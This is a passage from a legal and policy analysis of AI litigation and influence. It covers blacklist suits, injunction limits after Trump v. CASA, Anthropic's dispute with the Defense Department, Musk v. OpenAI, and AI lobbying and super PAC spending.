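DJI also lost its claim that the Department should have given it notice, four days before Hesai won on the same issue. Judge Garcia wrote both opinions and the law had not changed, but the companies' lawyers made different arguments. Besides a damaged reputation, such a claim requires proof either that the government automatically excluded the company from some contracts or that the label largely shut it out of its business. Hesai won on the first argument. DJI relied on the second, which failed because the company still led the world market. Its brief mentioned the ban on Department contracts but did not develop the point, so the court treated it as forfeited.

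All five companies eventually won something, which makes Anthropic's defeat in the D.C. Circuit look unusual. But the sample is small and not random. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) reports that the Department added more than twenty parent companies in June. Most listed companies never sue, and those that do probably have better cases. The five lawsuits show that judges examine blacklists seriously, but not whether the next company would win.

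### Who an injunction protects after *Trump v. CASA*

When a court rules against a federal policy, its order may now protect only the people who sued. In early 2025, three district judges issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief, even if other people benefit incidentally, but the order should go no further than the plaintiff needs.

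This changes little for Anthropic, because the government designated only that company, so an order protecting it covers the whole designation. It matters much more for a policy that applies to all developers. If a developer persuaded a judge that Hegseth's January memorandum requiring "any lawful use" clauses was illegal, an injunction would let that developer negotiate without the clause, but its rivals would still have to accept it or sue. If they sued in different parts of the country, the Department might have to follow different rules for different suppliers until an appeal settled the question.

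There are other ways to get a uniform result. A judge may be able to vacate an agency's policy for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, though the government disputes this power and the Supreme Court did not decide the question. Plaintiffs can also bring a class action, in which a few people sue for a larger group. The class must be too large for everyone to join the case individually, so the few companies that make frontier models would struggle to qualify, while the thousands of contractors who use those models could qualify more easily. A trade association might also win relief that covers its members.

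Nationwide orders did not always give consistent answers either. On April 7, 2023, a Texas judge suspended the federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, while a judge in Washington State ordered the government to keep it available in 17 states and the District of Columbia. Such a conflict could still happen after *CASA*, because the Texas judge acted under the Administrative Procedure Act, and *CASA* did not limit orders under that law.

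The same limit affects challenges to state AI laws in federal court. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), the Supreme Court let Idaho enforce a law on medical treatment for minors against everyone except the plaintiffs while the case continued. A judge who blocks a state AI law for xAI may therefore have to leave it in force for OpenAI.

### Are legislatures and officials more consistent?

Developers can usually manage differences between state laws more easily than contradictory court rulings. They can read the laws in advance and follow the strictest, as they can with the RAISE Act and SB 53, unless one state forbids what another requires. Court rulings arrive one at a time, and companies may not know which facts will matter until a judge has ruled. Courts also still disagree about basic questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product and how closely to examine a law that makes developers publish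 information.

Federal policy changes more abruptly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of some closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Defense Department's blacklists have also changed with the administration. The department listed Xiaomi in the last week of President Trump's first term and agreed to remove the company four months later, under President Biden, after losing in court.

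Officials also change their reasons without changing the result. In October 2024 the Department withdrew Hesai's listing and immediately relisted the company on additional grounds. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled on DJI's January 2025 listing, the Department had already relisted the company for new reasons, including alleged links to the People's Armed Police. Courts can therefore end up reviewing an explanation that the government has replaced.

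Judges can require an agency to explain why it treats similar companies differently, but the DJI case shows the limits of that power. DJI objected that the Department had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same Chinese recognition and made products with military uses. Judge Garcia answered that nothing suggested the Department had considered those companies and decided not to list them. A developer could make a stronger argument by pointing to OpenAI, which publicly ruled out some military uses of its models and still received an agreement. The Department negotiated with OpenAI, so it cannot easily say it never considered the company. The Department could reply that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not.

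Courts have one advantage over the other channels because judges must publish their reasons and higher courts can correct contradictions between their rulings. Only voters and, on some questions, the courts can correct contradictions between one administration's AI policy and the next.

### Rulings that could settle the Anthropic conflict

The full D.C. Circuit could resolve most of the conflict if it grants Anthropic's request for rehearing. One recognized ground for rehearing is that a panel's decision conflicts with the same court's earlier decisions, and *Hesai* gives Anthropic a good argument on that point. The effect would depend on which issue the judges chose:

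- If they adopted Judge Henderson's reading of "manipulate," the exclusion would fall without a ruling on motive.
- If they ruled only on notice, the Department could hear Anthropic properly and then exclude it again.
- If they ruled on retaliation, they would have to confront Judge Lin's findings directly.

If the full court refused to rehear the case, later panels would have to decide when a refusal to reconsider can excuse missing notice and when *Hesai* applies instead. Anthropic would then have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

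The Ninth Circuit could decide the First Amendment question if the government appealed Judge Lin's August judgment in time. Appeals courts review summary judgments afresh, so its judges would not have to defer to her conclusions about motive. They could agree with her, in which case two appeals courts would disagree about the same officials' motives. They could also find that the evidence leaves room for doubt and send the case to trial.

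Only the Supreme Court could set a single national rule on when the government may exclude a supplier that publicly explains why it refuses a contract term. A direct conflict between the Ninth and D.C. Circuits would make the justices more likely to take the case. If the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Anthropic on the definition alone, that conflict would disappear, and developers that publicly refuse a term would still not know how far the First Amendment protects them.

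## Legitimacy and capture: who decides, and who can afford to sue

If the Supreme Court takes the Anthropic dispute, nine unelected justices will decide how far the government may go against a developer that refuses a contract term. A court that strikes down the work of elected officials overrides the people those officials represent, a problem the law professor Alexander Bickel called the "countermajoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). Federal judges serve for life, so voters cannot remove them for a bad ruling on AI.

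Private lawsuits make the legitimacy problem worse, because the people who sue choose which question goes to court and when. Public Citizen and its allies want one judge in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing new models. If the judge agreed, people across the country and abroad would lose those models without a vote by their representatives. California's trial judges face elections but usually run unopposed, and only Californians vote in them.

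### What courts offer in place of votes

Defenders of courts reply that judges get their authority from the way they decide. A judge must hear both sides, rule only on the claims they bring, and publish reasons that a higher court can check. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic and the government each had 15 minutes to argue. Their main briefs were 12,890 and 12,966 words long, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. President Trump, by contrast, announced his ban on Claude in a social media post.

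Judges also mostly apply laws that legislatures wrote, and Congress can change a statute if it dislikes a court's reading. If Congress wanted to undo Judge Lin's narrow reading of Section 3252, the president would probably sign the bill. But he could veto a bill undoing the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of Section 4713, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A ruling that favors the executive can therefore last even if most legislators think it is wrong.

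Congress cannot reverse Judge Lin's First Amendment ruling, so Bickel's objection applies to it in full. The usual answer is that free speech rights protect people whom elected officials want to punish, so the rights would be useless if those officials could repeal them.

Some people also suspect that judges vote with the party of the president who appointed them. Judge Lin, a Biden appointee, ruled for Anthropic, and two Trump appointees ruled against it. But Judge Henderson, also a Republican appointee, sided with the company. Four judges are too few to settle the question.

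### Who was heard in the Anthropic cases

When the D.C. Circuit considered the merits, the judges received 15 amicus briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government.

| Supporters of Anthropic | Briefs | Who filed them |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials | 3 | Former service secretaries; former national security officials; Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology |
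| Former judges | 1 | 149 former judges with the Democracy Defenders Fund |
| Technology industry | 3 | TechNet and three other associations; ACT, an app developers' association; employees of OpenAI and Google |
| Civil liberties groups | 2 | The ACLU with the Center for Democracy and Technology; FIRE and four others |
| Religious and family groups | 2 | Catholic theologians; Faith Family Technology Network |
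| Investors and labor | 1 | Freedom Economy Business Association, several foundations and investors, and the American Federation of Teachers |
| Policy groups and scholars | 3 | Foundation for American Innovation and others; Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation; law professor Alan Rozenshtein |

The coalition was broad, including a taxpayers' group and a teachers' union, which rarely agree. But several of its members had money at stake. According to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), many companies in the four associations use Claude in products they sell to the government. The associations declared that neither party had written the brief, and that only they, their members or their lawyers had paid for it. They did not name the members who contributed.

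Amici can influence a judge's reasoning. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Judge Lin cited the technology industry's brief when she granted the March injunction. But Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit despite 15 briefs supporting it. Judges are supposed to apply the law, not count supporters, so amici cannot make a court respond to them. The panel also turned away two other would-be amici, James Lakner, who submitted a single page, and the Human Flag Association, which missed the deadline.

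The parties were Anthropic, the Department of War and Secretary Hegseth. Nobody took part on the grounds that the military might watch them with Claude or kill them with an autonomous weapon. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaign against government surveillance, came closest to representing people who might be watched. No organization of civilians in war zones filed a brief.

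These people would have struggled to bring their own cases. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance program because they could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected a suit by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike, ruling that choosing targets is a question for the political branches. The argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons reached a judge in 2026 only because a company with contracts to lose was willing to sue.

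That company could also have ended the argument by signing the deal that was close in early March. A private contract would then have set the limits on using Claude to watch Americans, and the people being watched would have had no way to object.

### What lawsuits hide

Court files are more open than most negotiations, but they have gaps. The public version of a 2025 motion for summary judgment in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI is redacted, and the Pentagon's explanation in the DJI case was blacked out.

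Settlements hide more from the public. Google and Character Technologies did not publish the terms when they settled with families over chatbot injuries. No jury heard the evidence about how Character Technologies designed its characters, so other families and regulators had less information to start with. Florida, where Megan Garcia sued, has refused since 1990 to enforce contracts that conceal a "public hazard." That law might cover a dangerous chatbot, but someone would have to ask a court to decide.

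### Why frequent litigants shape the law

A company can shape the law through settlements without influencing any judge. The American law professor Marc Galanter explained how in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished "one-shotters," who rarely go to court, such as accident victims, from "repeat players," who face many similar cases, such as insurers. Repeat players know the process, keep specialist lawyers, and write their contracts with future disputes in mind. They also care about the rules that will govern their later cases, so they settle cases they expect to lose and fight those they expect to win. One-shotters mostly care about their own result, so they will usually accept a good offer. Over time, the published rulings come to favor the repeat players.

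For example, suppose a family has a 70 percent chance of winning $10 million from a chatbot company that faces 20 similar claims. A ruling for the family would add $1 million to the cost of each of those claims, and a ruling for the company would cut the cost of each by $1 million. If the case goes to judgment, the company can expect to lose $7 million in damages and another $8 million on the other claims (a 70 percent chance of losing $20 million, minus a 30 percent chance of saving $20 million). Leaving legal fees aside, the company should be willing to pay up to $15 million to settle, and the family should accept anything over $7 million.

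If the family has only a 30 percent chance of winning, the same arithmetic gives $3 million in expected damages but an $8 million gain from the likely ruling. The company has no reason to offer a settlement, so it fights the case and usually wins, and later judges read only about the weak claim.

The example depends on a ruling that other judges follow, such as an appeals court decision. Garcia's case partly fits, because Google and Character Technologies settled before any appeals court could review Judge Conway's ruling. But companies have other reasons to settle with bereaved parents, including publicity, and Conway's unfavorable opinion survived the settlement.

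Galanter thought one-shotters could overcome some of their disadvantage by organizing. The families have begun to do this in the coordinated California suits against OpenAI. State attorneys general are repeat players too, and they can hold out for a ruling because they don't need compensation to pay their own bills. A law firm's interests can still differ from its client's, since the firm may prefer a quick settlement that pays its fee.

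Later research gave Galanter modest support. In 1987, Stanton Wheeler and colleagues reported that the stronger party won only slightly more often in state supreme court decisions from 1870 to 1970. That result may understate the advantage, because settled cases never reach a supreme court.

The federal government is the largest repeat player in American courts, and even a rich developer has little litigation experience by comparison. The Justice Department can choose which losses to appeal and, through its AI Litigation Task Force, which state laws to challenge. The government can also end a case by changing the disputed decision, as it did in Legion's case by withdrawing the export order, although nothing suggests that it did so to avoid a ruling.

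### Choosing a court and paying for the case

Many AI companies are based in or near San Francisco, so a few federal judges there hear an unusually large share of the disputes. Judge Lin, who heard Anthropic's case, also dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

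Some plaintiffs sue away from where they are based. In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, claiming that the deal to build ChatGPT into iPhones shut out competitors. Judge Mark Pittman, who saw little connection between the case and the city, jokingly encouraged the companies to move their headquarters there. In September 2026 Musk's side asked to drop the claims against Apple but not those against OpenAI, and the judge demanded an explanation, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). Keeping only the claims against a direct rival could equally well reflect a competitive tactic or a private deal with Apple.

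Even a short case is expensive. OpenAI wants xAI to pay $1 million in legal fees for the trade secrets suit, which Judge Lin dismissed twice without a trial (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). Families can sue anyway because their lawyers usually work for a share of any award, often a third or more. This arrangement suits a wrongful death claim worth millions, but not a person who was watched unlawfully without losing money or who wants a safer product instead of damages.

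People who cannot afford to sue need a nonprofit or a wealthy backer, and backers can have their own aims. The investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against Gawker, a news site that had angered Thiel. The jury awarded Hogan $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. Federal courts still have no nationwide rule requiring litigants to disclose who is paying for a case.

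### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk needed no outside funding to sue OpenAI in 2024. He had co-founded it as a nonprofit in 2015 and given it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). When he sued, he owned a competitor, xAI. He claimed that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity and not for profit.

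The remedies Musk wanted would have changed who controls a leading AI developer. He asked for up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of both men, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Shortly before the trial he asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which weakened the charge that he was suing for personal gain. But he still had an interest in slowing a competitor, and OpenAI countersued, claiming that this was his real purpose. Musk admitted on the witness stand that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own.

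A charity has no owners who can sue when its leaders abandon its purpose, so state attorneys general usually bring such cases. OpenAI argued that Musk therefore had no standing to sue. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk replied that the law lets people sue if a charity solicited their donations and then misused them. California's attorney general had declined to join his suit.

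Musk first asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch," but she thought his story plausible enough for a jury, according to Fortune (2025). She refused the injunction the next month.

The trial began in April 2026, and the judge kept AI safety mostly out of it. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to SecurityWeek. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Musk, she ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the case. Her ruling was legally sound, because the question was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. But it left the jury with what Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described as a fight over whether Altman or Musk could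 put safety ahead of money and control. Protesters critical of both men gathered regularly outside the courthouse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Nine jurors from the San Francisco Bay Area decided Musk's case against OpenAI in two hours, on timing alone. The claim for breach of charitable trust had a three-year limit. The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI counted from Musk's last direct donations in 2017 and the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete until 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits. The judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground because the facts were in dispute. The jury's role was advisory, but on May 18 she accepted its finding that Musk had sued too late.

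The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality," attacked the judge as an "activist," and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, predicts that the appeal will depend on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. A win on appeal might therefore lead only to another trial.

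Public officials had already obtained some of what the suit was supposedly about. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on certain conditions. One was that directors of the new for-profit company consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety. The attorneys general negotiated in private, but they had clear legal authority over the charity and, unlike Musk, did not own a rival company. Musk's suit may have strengthened their position by giving OpenAI a reason to want the matter closed.

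The case also burdened people outside it. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. One recipient was Encode, a small group that had backed Musk's request for an injunction and campaigned for California's SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, objected that the company had also demanded his communications about SB 53. Answering a subpoena takes a much larger share of a small group's budget than sending one takes of OpenAI's.

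### Lobbying and elections

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because each company has a great deal at stake and each voter has very little. Spending on AI policy is consistent with his argument. Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted a combined 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

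Developers that go to court also lobby. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists worked on export controls and met Commerce Department officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Commerce imposed and lifted its order on Claude Fable 5 during the second quarter. Lobbying disclosures show how much Anthropic spent but not what its lobbyists said, whereas anyone can read its court briefs.

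Much more money went into the 2026 elections, largely through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. It raised $80.8 million, including $12.5 million from the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the spending tracker Citation Needed. Brockman is also a major donor. On the other side, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

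*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from election records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and lost his race for Congress in June. Overall, the groups that favored safety rules outspent their opponents, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to a June tally in Fortune (2026).

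A group's win rate is poor evidence of its influence. Leading the Future's candidates won 25 of their first 26 primaries, and Public First Action's won every race except Bores's, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Both groups could do so well only because they mostly backed different candidates, many of whom probably would have won anyway. In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money may work better as a threat. A state legislator who watched Bores face millions of dollars of hostile advertising has a reason to hesitate before sponsoring a similar bill, and election results would not show that effect.

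Disclosure is incomplete here too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

Pressure for stricter rules can also be a form of capture, since large developers can afford costs that would bankrupt a startup. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. SB 53 is weak evidence for the charge, because its heaviest duties do not apply to small developers.

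### Moving between companies and government

People also carry influence from job to job. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, and Emil Michael was an Uber executive before he ran the Department of War's negotiations with Anthropic. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Such moves bring the government expertise it lacks, but officials may be judging former colleagues, future employers or their competitors.

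Judges face stricter rules. Federal law requires them to step aside from a case if they own even one share in a party, and lawyers may not discuss the case with them privately. But in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* found that 131 federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held stock.

Even if every judge followed the rules, money would still matter. The law professor Einer Elhauge argued in 1991 that the groups best at lobbying tend to be best at litigation too, because both depend on money and organization. Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk have all pursued their interests through both. Lobbying and litigation differ most for people with neither money nor organization. Character Technologies had to answer Megan Garcia's complaint, and a judge had to rule on it, whereas a member of Congress can ignore a letter from her.
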